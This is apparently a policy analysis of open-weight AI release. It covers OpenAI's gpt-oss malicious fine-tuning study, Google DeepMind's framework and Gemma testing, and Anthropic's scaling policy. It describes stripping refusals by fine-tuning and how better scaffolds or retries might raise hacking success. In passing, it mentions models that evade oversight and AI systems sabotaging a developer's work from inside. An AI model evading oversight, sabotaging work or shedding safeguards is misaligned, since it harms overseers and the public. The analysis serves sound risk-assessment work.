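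The study also tested whether OpenAI's data filtering had left any protection in the weights. OpenAI had reused an older filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The filter therefore added nothing measurable to *r*, the share of risk that surviving safeguards block. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed the flagged documents entirely from a model's training data, and the model scored at about the level of chance. The two results are compatible because a model can still learn plenty about a subject from half the data.

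Wallace and colleagues find the filter's failure somewhat reassuring, since it may mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing biology text. But they did not test further training on the filtered-out documents, and they list it among the study's limitations as a way someone might get more out of the model.

### Hacking: almost no gain from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for hacking slightly raised the score on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. In the tests reported in OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on these challenges. No model completed an unaided attack on any of five simulated networks, which required chaining several steps together. So the factor *f*, by which malicious fine-tuning multiplies the inherent risk, was close to 1 for hacking.

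Part of the explanation is that the original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals achieved nothing. The browser did not help much either. Even after training, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model's failures usually came from a general weakness in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, giving up on promising approaches too early, or mishandling its tools.

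The researchers tried three other ways to raise the scores: training on an earlier OpenAI model's successful solutions, letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and simply allowing more attempts. None gave more than about four points or would have brought the model level with o3. To estimate how far retries alone could go, they fitted this curve to the results:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

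When *α* = 1, this is the formula for independent attempts applied earlier to Meta's 75% rule. An *α* below 1 means that each retry adds less than an independent attempt would, because a model that fails a puzzle once tends to fail it again in the same way. According to the fit, a 75% success rate on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter attacks on live systems, where failures attract attention. The figure is a rough extrapolation, since OpenAI's standard procedure ran each challenge 16 times and nobody has checked the curve at several hundred attempts.

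### Why o3 served as the yardstick

OpenAI defines the threshold for High in words, so deciding what score meets it takes judgement. It avoided that problem by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had already found to be below High in both domains. If gpt-oss could do no more than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it was also below High.

The argument holds if its premises are true, and the first is that OpenAI judged o3 correctly. The margin for error was small in biology. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it beat the expert baselines on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The margin was wider in hacking, because OpenAI considered even its most capable released models well below the threshold.

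The argument also requires the scores to rank the models by how dangerous they really are. gpt-oss scored a point above o3 on one test, matched it on SecureBio's average and scored below it on the others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on which test one picks and that some confidence intervals are several points wide. The TroubleshootingBench comparison used 52 questions, so a single question is worth nearly two points. "Below o3" is therefore a general impression from about a dozen tests. The results don't suggest that gpt-oss was much stronger than o3, but in biology a model slightly above o3 might have counted as High.

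One difference favours OpenAI's conclusion. Gpt-oss handles only text, whereas much laboratory work involves looking at things, and o3 can interpret images.

The inference is weakest on what happens after release. The High threshold depends only on capability, so the two models received the same rating for similar scores, even though OpenAI could correct a mistake about o3 but not one about gpt-oss. Requiring an open model to score somewhat lower than o3 would have been reasonable, but neither the study nor the model card sets such a margin.

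### Did gpt-oss advance open models in biology?

The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and according to OpenAI, these newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss on the original schedule, it would have had less of this evidence. SecureBio finished its analysis before the two models appeared, so its comparison covers only DeepSeek.

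The comparison made gpt-oss look riskier because only gpt-oss had been fine-tuned for biology and given a browser. With the same treatment, the Chinese models would probably have scored higher than they did. The fairest comparison used the published gpt-oss without a browser. On most tests, at least one other open model scored at or near its level.

On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss beat the open competitors by a statistically significant margin. This may be the best of the four tests, because scientists wrote the questions from procedures that they had used themselves and that cannot be found online, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", which fairly summarises the mixed results. A later section discusses whether such small additions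 should count in a developer's favour.

They also warn, as Tse and colleagues do, that a series of small steps could bring open models to High or Critical.

### What METR and the other reviewers examined

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. They received an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from a fine-tuned o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They therefore made their recommendations before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss.

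METR reports that OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with drawing out dangerous abilities or with additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge the merits of releasing the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR states that the approval process did not change its conclusions, though METR removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

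By OpenAI's count the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Some of the changes mattered:

- OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models on it again.
- It added training data on finding mistakes in protocols, so that the attack aimed at the model's weakest skill.
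- It created TroubleshootingBench, the test on which gpt-oss most clearly outdid other open models.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. It did not apply a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts, to every test because it expected little gain. It kept ProtocolQA as part of its High assessment, although a reviewer found the test an imperfect match for real laboratory work. It also did not calculate how well closed models would do if their refusals counted as failures, which would have shown how much an open model adds for someone whose requests hosted models refuse. OpenAI said this calculation would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, which is true but is also a limitation of those questions.

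METR submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and believes OpenAI carried out five of the six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

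OpenAI's omission of the thresholds affects the central argument more than any of the technical omissions. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 or somewhat worse, but they must take OpenAI's word that o3 was below the thresholds and cannot tell by how much. Publishing the thresholds might help an attacker a little, by showing which abilities OpenAI considers most important, but OpenAI has already published the tests.

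### What the experiment could have missed

The seven-figure budget is an assumption about the attacker, and the study does not report what OpenAI's own runs cost. The budget may not fall far short of the cost of training such a model from scratch. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, the 2.1 million hours that gpt-oss-120b took to train would cost about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker's disadvantages relative to OpenAI are mainly a lack of know-how and the cost of failed experiments, and both shrink as methods spread.

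The reviewers were not asked about anyone with a larger budget. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own legitimate purposes and then releases the improved weights. A malicious user could download that version without having the budget or skill to do the retraining. The start-up would also have better biological data than OpenAI's researchers, who describe their own training sets as small and incomplete. The researchers' hacking data included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

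OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category. Wallace and colleagues considered the model far from High capability in that category, and thought further training unlikely to help much because it had already trained extensively on software and research tasks. That seems right for a model of this size. OpenAI rates chemical and biological capability together, but all the tests in that category concern biology, even though the malicious fine-tuning data included some chemistry. The finding that gpt-oss stays below High for chemical weapons therefore depends on the assumption that chemistry would have followed the same pattern as biology.

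The hardest problem is tools developed after the release, because the weights will still be available when those tools exist. The researchers gave the model a terminal and a browser in a fairly simple setup. They cite earlier work that got better results with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of the model. A better scaffold could reduce the hacking failures described above, such as poor timekeeping and abandoned leads, without any change to the weights. The low cyber scores are therefore less reassuring about what the model could do in 2027 than about what it could do in August 2025.

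An attacker with better tools in 2027 would probably apply them to a newer, stronger open model than gpt-oss, if one exists. That would reduce the harm attributable to gpt-oss but not the total harm.

### Since the release

No outside team appears to have repeated the whole experiment, so its result has been neither confirmed nor contradicted. Anyone can download and fine-tune gpt-oss, but repeating the experiment exactly would require OpenAI's private datasets and training system. An outside team could still usefully test whether a different method raises the model's harmful capabilities further. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations has a slightly different abstract, in which the researchers no longer mention the decision to release and instead conclude that publishing gpt-oss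 adds only limited harm.

OpenAI has since published other open weights without a new test of this kind. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models to sort content according to a written policy that the user supplies. OpenAI reasons in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) that its earlier worst-case estimates also apply to the new models because it used no additional biological or cybersecurity data. The full document, *Technical Report* (2025), covers how well the models classify content and how safely they behave if someone uses them for chat, but it has no tests of biological or hacking ability.

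The reasoning is sound for models this similar to the ones they were built from. An attacker who wanted a dangerous model could start from gpt-oss itself, which had already been public for almost three months, and would have little reason to prefer a version specialised in moderation. But any error in the original study would also affect this conclusion, and the argument would weaken with each further generation of derived models. OpenAI's condition that no biological or hacking data went into the fine-tuning is a sensible minimum. A gain in general ability to carry out long tasks could matter as much, because weakness at such tasks held gpt-oss back in hacking.

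In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. It is poorly suited to being turned into a weapon, so a fine-tuning test on the scale of the gpt-oss study would make little sense. None of the nine items OpenAI lists among its releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 is an open-weight model. The gpt-oss study therefore seems to remain OpenAI's only full test of a general-purpose model before publishing its weights.

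The comparison with o3 would not work for a model as capable as OpenAI's current ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in both hacking and biology, including Luna, the cheapest. An open model with Luna's abilities would therefore be over the threshold before anyone fine-tuned it. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

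## Google DeepMind's framework: open release where benefits outweigh risks

Meta and OpenAI both promise to guard the weights of a dangerous model, but neither explains how that promise fits with publishing them. Google DeepMind addresses this conflict in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), which lets the company waive its usual weight security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Version 3.1 was still the newest on the company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* at the end of July.

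The clause lets Google DeepMind publish a model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. A dangerous model must also pass a separate test of its safeguards, and publication makes that test very hard to pass.

### The deployment test and the security test

Google DeepMind's main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and acceleration of AI research. Version 3.1 of the framework added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers models so good at understanding their situation and avoiding oversight that Google DeepMind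 cannot rule out that they would undermine human control.

Google DeepMind accepts a model that reaches none of these levels. Before outsiders get a model that has reached a misuse level, it applies two tests:

- **Deployment test:** Google DeepMind must judge that the safeguards have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level.
- **Security test:** The weights must have the recommended level of protection, or Google DeepMind must judge their protection adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches the protection of similar models. Failing both, the company must judge that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

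The document seems to require a model to meet both the security test and the deployment test before external deployment, though it has no "and" between them. Google DeepMind notes that it requires the deployment test only for external deployment, and the note would be pointless if meeting the security test alone were enough. Publishing weights counts as external deployment, which the glossary defines as release to anyone outside Google, including the general public.

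Google DeepMind bases its recommended protection on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, that ranks security by how capable a thief it should stop. For the misuse levels, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for the two AI research thresholds. It recommends no security level for the tracked levels, so whether a model that has reached only a tracked level passes the security test is a matter of judgement.

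The benefits clause applies even at the highest threshold, which a model reaches if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Google DeepMind recommends "exceptional security" for such a model because open access to it could be catastrophic. The company seems very unlikely to release one openly, but it has not set a level above which it would disregard the benefits of release.

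The benefits clause is an exemption that Google DeepMind can use at its own discretion. It makes publishing a model easier and doesn't affect hosting. A separate release criterion, as defined earlier, would instead add a requirement for published models. The deployment test treats release as ordinary deployment with fewer safeguards.

### How the clause entered the framework

| Version | Role of the benefits clause | Who approves the response to a dangerous model |
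|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | None | Not named |
| 2.0, February 2025 | A reason to adjust the recommended security levels | Bodies "such as" three named councils |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Also a way to pass the security test | An unnamed "governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Extended to the tracked levels | An unnamed "governance function" |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was in some ways better suited to open weights than its successors. In a footnote, the company said a model's capabilities included whatever "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding" would add. It also planned deployment safeguards for models "and their descendants", a phrase that fits a published model and its retrained copies well. If a model neared a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add protocols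 to prevent deployment without those safeguards. It listed the balance between reducing risk and "fostering access and innovation" as a subject for future work.

The benefits clause first appeared in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which the company announced as setting out "stronger security protocols". The clause was in a paragraph on how Google DeepMind might adjust its recommended security levels if its "empirical understanding of the risks" changed. This was an odd place for it, because judging benefits is different from learning more about risks. Version 2.0 also dropped the footnote on fine-tuning.

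Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept that paragraph and repeated the clause in the criteria for accepting risk. The security levels are recommendations to the whole industry, but Google DeepMind uses the criteria to decide whether it may deploy a particular model, so the clause could now settle the security question for one release. The criteria were loose at that point, since Google DeepMind introduced them with the words "if, for example".

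Version 3.1 tightened the wording by removing "for example", so the two tests now read as conditions that a model has to meet. The same version raised the recommended security for misuse levels from 2 to 2+, so the benefits clause now waives more protection than before.

### Can a published model pass the deployment test?

Google DeepMind has said since 2024 that it protects model weights because people who obtain them may be able to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model" and use its dangerous abilities. That is also the main argument against publishing the weights.

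The safeguards that Google DeepMind lists for the deployment test are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection and patching, user verification, and rewards for people who report flaws. Of these, only the easily undone safety training would remain after publication. The company also lists what its assessment of residual risk could take into account, including

- the chance that people will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards
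- improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment
- the scale of the deployment
- past attempts at misuse
- what other public models can already do, which a later section examines.

The first three count heavily against publication. The record of misuse is less useful for open models, since their developers hear of few attempts.

A model at a critical level could still pass the deployment test if its safeguards survived retraining, which might be possible with filtered training data, or if Google DeepMind set the acceptable level of risk high. The company gives no figure for acceptable risk, but it writes that it should assess safeguards "holistically" and in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A team that wanted to release a model could cite this wording to weigh the benefits of release in the deployment test as well.

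Google DeepMind may have meant the benefits clause only to exempt openly released models from the security test, which they would otherwise fail because nobody can keep published weights secure. On this narrow reading, the clause is harmless, because a model must still pass the deployment test with its weights published. On a broader reading, open release depends only on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The text favours the narrow reading, since the deployment test has no exception for published weights. But the clause is the only mention of open release in the acceptance rules, so a reader looking for the rule on open weights will probably take it to be the whole rule.

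Google DeepMind's reasons for choosing Level 2+ for CBRN weapons also count against waiving that level. The company writes that a leak of weights with this capability "could be highly damaging". It does not recommend stronger protection because the actors who would gain most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Publishing the weights would give those actors access to them.

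### Who weighs the benefits, and how

One argument for counting benefits is that a fixed limit on risk ignores what people lose when a developer withholds a model, which for hacking tools may include better defence. Google DeepMind cites automated cyber-defence as one reason not to recommend stronger security at its cyber threshold. Reasonable people could therefore accept slightly more risk from a model that would do a great deal of good, but they would still need to know how the company compares benefits with risks.

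The deployment test compares the risk after release with a fixed limit, while the benefits clause compares it with the benefits. The release in the first test case carries a risk of 15, so under the benefits clause it would need benefits worth more than 15 on the same scale. A model ten times as dangerous would need benefits worth more than 150. More capable models usually bring both more risk and more benefits, so the benefits clause does not necessarily get harder to pass as models become more dangerous, whereas a fixed limit does.

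The result also depends on what Google DeepMind compares publication with. In the first test case, hosting the model would already deliver many of its benefits with a residual risk of 1, so the relevant question is whether the additional benefits of publishing, such as privacy and the freedom to adapt the model, outweigh an additional risk of 14. The phrase "benefits of the open release" could mean these additional benefits or all the model's benefits. The second meaning makes the clause much easier to satisfy. Google DeepMind does not say whether its own commercial gains count, or how to weigh small, likely benefits to many people against an unlikely catastrophe.

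The clause begins "we assess", but the company does not say who makes the assessment. Version 2.0 named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would review and approve its response when a model came close to a threshold. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, but it is one paragraph long and names nobody. In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security but called the governance section thin. The commentator wrote that readers cannot tell who is responsible for which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentator also wanted Google DeepMind to explain how significant harm from CBRN weapons differs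 from severe harm, since that is the only difference between the tracked and critical levels.

Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing its weighing of the benefits. It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and it may consider telling other organisations. A company that had just judged a model worth publishing might well conclude that the model did not fit this description. Outsiders might then learn of the decision only when the weights appeared online.

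### Whether Gemma is a frontier model

Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps those of its stronger Gemini models private. The rules above apply to "frontier AI models", which the glossary defines partly as models whose general abilities in reasoning and in acting as agents "near or exceed those of other Google models".

Taken literally, this covers almost every new release, because a new Gemma only has to beat an old one. Google DeepMind presumably means its best models, in which case it matters how close counts as "near". Gemma 4, the most capable generation as of July 2026, comes in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by the Gemma team at Google DeepMind, cites Gemma 4's score on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. On 19 June, Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd with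 1451 points, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1508. Under the usual rating formula, a 57-point gap means that people would prefer the Gemma answer about 42% of the time. That seems near, but Arena mostly measures how much people like the answers to their everyday questions, and its scores are much weaker evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

Under the framework's glossary, Gemma 4 is a new model rather than a version of Gemini 3, so an assessment of Gemini 3 does not automatically cover it. The glossary counts two models as the same if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Gemma 4 uses research from Gemini 3, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, describes it as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

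For models "not on the frontier", Google DeepMind says only that it "may" check whether they need a full assessment. The check considers a model's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks, and does not require tests of dangerous abilities. Like Meta's Muse Glimmer, a Gemma model can therefore fall outside its developer's framework because the developer has a more capable model. This makes some sense for hosted models, since an attacker would rather misuse the more capable one, but less sense for open weights, because the stronger Gemini models have a host's controls and downloaded Gemma models do not.

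### What Google DeepMind tested before releasing Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains how Google DeepMind decides how much to test its open models. The company calls for "rigorous risk assessment" because releasing weights is irreversible. Its rule of thumb is that thoroughly testing a more capable model often provides enough assurance about a weaker one. It therefore ran a "streamlined" set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved in-depth tests of dangerous abilities for models that might pose a heightened risk.

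Google DeepMind tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with many synthetic adversarial prompts, and human raters found that the answers seldom broke its content policies. Because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than earlier Gemma models, the company also tested its knowledge of CBRN weapons. It used its own multiple-choice questions for biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a similar method from other researchers for chemical hazards. It found that the models' knowledge was low.

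This evidence was relevant but limited. A multiple-choice test measures what a model knows but reveals little about whether it can guide someone through a procedure. The report includes no score and no result from a version fine-tuned to be more dangerous.

The rule of thumb also assumes that Google DeepMind has drawn out the full ability of both models. If it has, and a strong Gemini model is below a threshold, a weaker Gemma model probably is too. But an outsider can train Gemma on a dangerous subject and does not have Gemini's weights. The sound comparison is therefore between the strong model and a maliciously fine-tuned copy of the weak one, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. The rule also gives no assurance once the stronger model itself reaches a threshold.

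Gemma 4 is much more capable than Gemma 3. Its 31-billion-parameter version scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests practical command-line work, the score rose from 4% to 36%. The reasoning that led Google DeepMind to test Gemma 3 on CBRN weapons applies more strongly to Gemma 4, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no CBRN or hacking results and does not mention malicious fine-tuning.

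Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 for content such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, and reported few violations and a clear improvement on Gemma 3. It ran these tests without safety filters, which is sensible because people will run the model without them. But the results apply only to the models as published. According to the model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, the company also released pre-trained versions, which have not had the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse, so anyone who starts from one of them has few refusals to remove.

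In the model card, Google DeepMind also states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". For the hosted Gemini 3 Pro, those evaluations included the framework's tests of severe risks, which the company reported separately in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If it ran the same tests on Gemma 4, it left the results out of both the technical report and the model card. The company may have meant only the content-safety tests, as the harms listed beside the statement suggest, in which case the claim is weaker than it appears. On its product page, *Gemma 4*, the company instead claims "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols" as for its private models. Such protocols can assure customers that nobody has tampered with the official file, but they do not limit what people do with it.

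The technical report for Gemma 4 refers to the commitments in Google DeepMind's framework and cites the 2024 announcement of the first version. Under a footnote in that version, the company would have had to consider what foreseeable fine-tuning could add to the model. But the citation is more likely left over from an earlier report than a sign that the company applied the first version. The product page gives rankings dated 2 April 2026, so the first Gemma 4 models probably came out while version 3.0 was in force.

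None of this shows that Gemma 4 is dangerous. Several larger open models scored as well or better on Arena. In both *Gemma 2* (2024) and the Gemma 3 report, Google DeepMind argued that releasing the model would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because stronger open models were available. It does not repeat the argument for Gemma 4, which outscored many much larger models. Gemma 4 31B also needs only about 19 gigabytes of memory in compressed form, so people who cannot run a trillion-parameter model can run and retrain it.

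The Gemma reports set a stricter standard for weighing benefits against risks than the framework does. In both the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports, Google DeepMind writes that it will share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks. The framework, which deals with far more dangerous models, requires only that the benefits "outweigh" the risks. Neither report explains how the company weighed the two. For benefits, it offers the general belief that openness spreads the gains from AI across society and, in the Gemma 3 report, examples such as an image-safety classifier built on Gemma 3. For risks, it says it had received no reports of malicious use by March 2025, which is only mildly reassuring for models that people run on their own computers.

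### The first and second test cases under Google DeepMind's rules

The model in the first test case is over the biological threshold. Google DeepMind could host it after a review of its safety case, with the weights secured at Level 2+. If Google DeepMind wanted to publish the weights, the benefits clause could let the model pass the security test, but the model should still fail the deployment test because its risk is 15 and the limit is 2. On the narrow reading, the framework therefore blocks the release.

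Whether it would do so in practice depends on a group that the company does not name. They would have to disregard the safety case for hosting and assess the model again without the safeguards that publication removes. Unlike OpenAI's rules, Google DeepMind's do not list publishing weights as a reason to reassess a model. The company repeats a capability assessment when a new version of a model is more capable, and publishing the same version does not make it more capable. Google DeepMind does require a review of residual risk before external deployments. A careful reviewer would treat publication as a new deployment, but a less careful one could conclude that the company had already approved the model.

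Version 3.1 deals poorly with the second test case, in which fine-tuning would push a model with a risk of 1.5 over the threshold. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable to deploy if it has not reached any level, so neither test applies. The company does try to test models with the software and computing power that people are likely to add, along with "other augmentations". Fine-tuning could be one of these, but unlike Meta, Google DeepMind has no rule that requires testing with fine-tuning before it releases weights. Version 1.0 counted foreseeable fine-tuning as part of a model's capabilities, so it would have put the same model over the threshold.

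Two features of version 3.1 might still catch the problem. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level, and a model at 1.5 might trigger one. But the alerts warn that future models may reach the critical level, and the company may respond by moving the threshold if it considers the model still distant from that level. The tracked level for CBRN weapons is more promising. If a risk of 1.5 is enough to reach it, Google DeepMind must run the deployment test before release. It would then have to consider how people might later disable the safeguards and improve the model, and could discover that a retrained copy crosses the critical level. Google DeepMind has not explained how far the tracked level is below the critical one, so outsiders cannot tell whether this model would reach it. If the model were a small Gemma that the company did not regard as frontier AI, it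 might not check for either level.

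## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the protection of weights

Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic has no clause that lets it waive weight security for an open release. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not mention publishing weights, whether Anthropic's own or anyone else's. Earlier versions did, and in them Anthropic doubted that a dangerous model could pass the company's tests once people could download it.

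Anthropic appears never to have published the weights of a Claude model, so it has not had to apply the policy to a release of weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied wanting a ban on open models, but that does not commit the company to anything about its own weights, so any rule on releasing them has to come from the policy.

### From a rule to a footnote

In the original version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the leading models of the time, including Claude 2. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

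Before Anthropic deployed an ASL-3 model, leading experts had to try to get help from it that would significantly enable a catastrophe, and fail. If the deployment included "release of weights" or a fine-tuning API, the experts had to attack the model in that form too, and still find no important catastrophic misuse. Anthropic warned that such tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass, because fine-tuning could easily remove the safeguards. This was a separate rule of the same type as Meta's, with a harder test but the same standard for passing.

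| Version | What Anthropic wrote about releasing weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Expert attacks on an ASL-3 model must cover released weights | Separate rule |
| 2.0, October 2024, and 2.2, May 2025 | A footnote: the tests may be impossible to pass if weights are released | Ordinary deployment with fewer safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Nothing | Not addressed |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept only the warning, as a footnote. The warning was a prediction, not a requirement, so deleting it would not have changed what a model had to pass. The requirement covered any "generally accessible systems", which must include weights that anyone can download. Version 3.4 has neither the rule nor the footnote. Anthropic has logged no changes concerning released weights since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the footnote presumably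 disappeared in that rewrite.

### Can Anthropic publish what it must keep from thieves?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the strongest implied ban on releasing model weights. It required Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

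The deployment standard alone would have stopped almost any release of weights. It required Anthropic to show that the system could withstand expert attacks, that Anthropic would find and fix jailbreaks promptly, and that it would monitor the system against evidence chosen in advance. Anthropic cannot do the last two for copies on other people's computers.

Under the security standard, Anthropic had to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights, and it expected security and related work to require 5–10% of its staff. The attackers it considered included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. Publishing the weights would let all these groups obtain them without theft.

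Anthropic defined its security standards as protection against "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". A lawyer for open release could argue that this does not cover a company publishing its own weights. But Anthropic also said that the standards should maintain the "controlled use" of models throughout their lifecycle, "from development to deployment", and nobody controls the use of published weights. OpenAI's wording ties security controls to development, so it is a weaker basis for objecting to publication.

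When Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the standard in May 2025, it explained that the danger from weapons-capable models came from many users having access to "unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, was more likely than theft to give them that access. Publishing the weights would do so more surely than either. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to delete the weights of any model it could not secure adequately, which would achieve little if other people had copies.

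The implied ban was much weaker for AI research. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic triggered the security standard but not the deployment standard. Anthropic also had to make a case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It wrote that the threats at this level generally did not depend on stolen weights, because it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside. A release would still have violated the wording of the security standard, but the standard's purpose is a much weaker argument against release here than it is for weapons.

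### Models below the threshold

Version 2.2 of the policy applied ASL-2 standards to every Claude model, regardless of its capabilities. Anthropic had to enforce its usage policy, detect misuse automatically and restrict copies of the weights on its networks to approved systems. Read literally, the duty to detect misuse ruled out publishing the weights of any Claude model.

I doubt that Anthropic meant this as a judgement about danger. In 2023 it wrote that merely possessing the models of the day posed no significant risk of catastrophe, and that it would protect their weights as "core intellectual property", which an owner can choose to give away. The first version of the policy also required no protection for storing or deploying ASL-1 models, so Anthropic could have published a model like the language models of 2018 without breaking any rule. Later versions made ASL-2 the minimum, probably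 because Anthropic had no reason to write rules for models it would never sell.

The argument that a developer cannot publish weights it must guard depends on why it guards them. The argument is sound where theft could lead to a catastrophe. Where the risk is lower, it shows only that Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, which could disappear if its business interests changed.

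### What the third version changes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February 2026 rewrite, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now relies heavily on two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk of Anthropic's models.

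The policy still implies a ban on releasing the weights of models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for these models, including filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and it cannot do that for weights on other people's computers. The plan to keep filters running is now a stronger reason against release than the duty to guard weights, which version 3.4 summarises as "a number of noteworthy security controls".

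Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, confirm that Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections. It has weakened its promises about future models. Protection against theft by the most capable states, which version 2.2 required for the highest level of AI research ability, is now an industry recommendation that Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone. The implied ban on publishing shrinks with it, in several ways:

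- **Automated research:** Anthropic's own plan for a model that could replace its research staff includes ambitious security projects, but does not commit it to any particular level of protection for the weights.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons:** the thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons.
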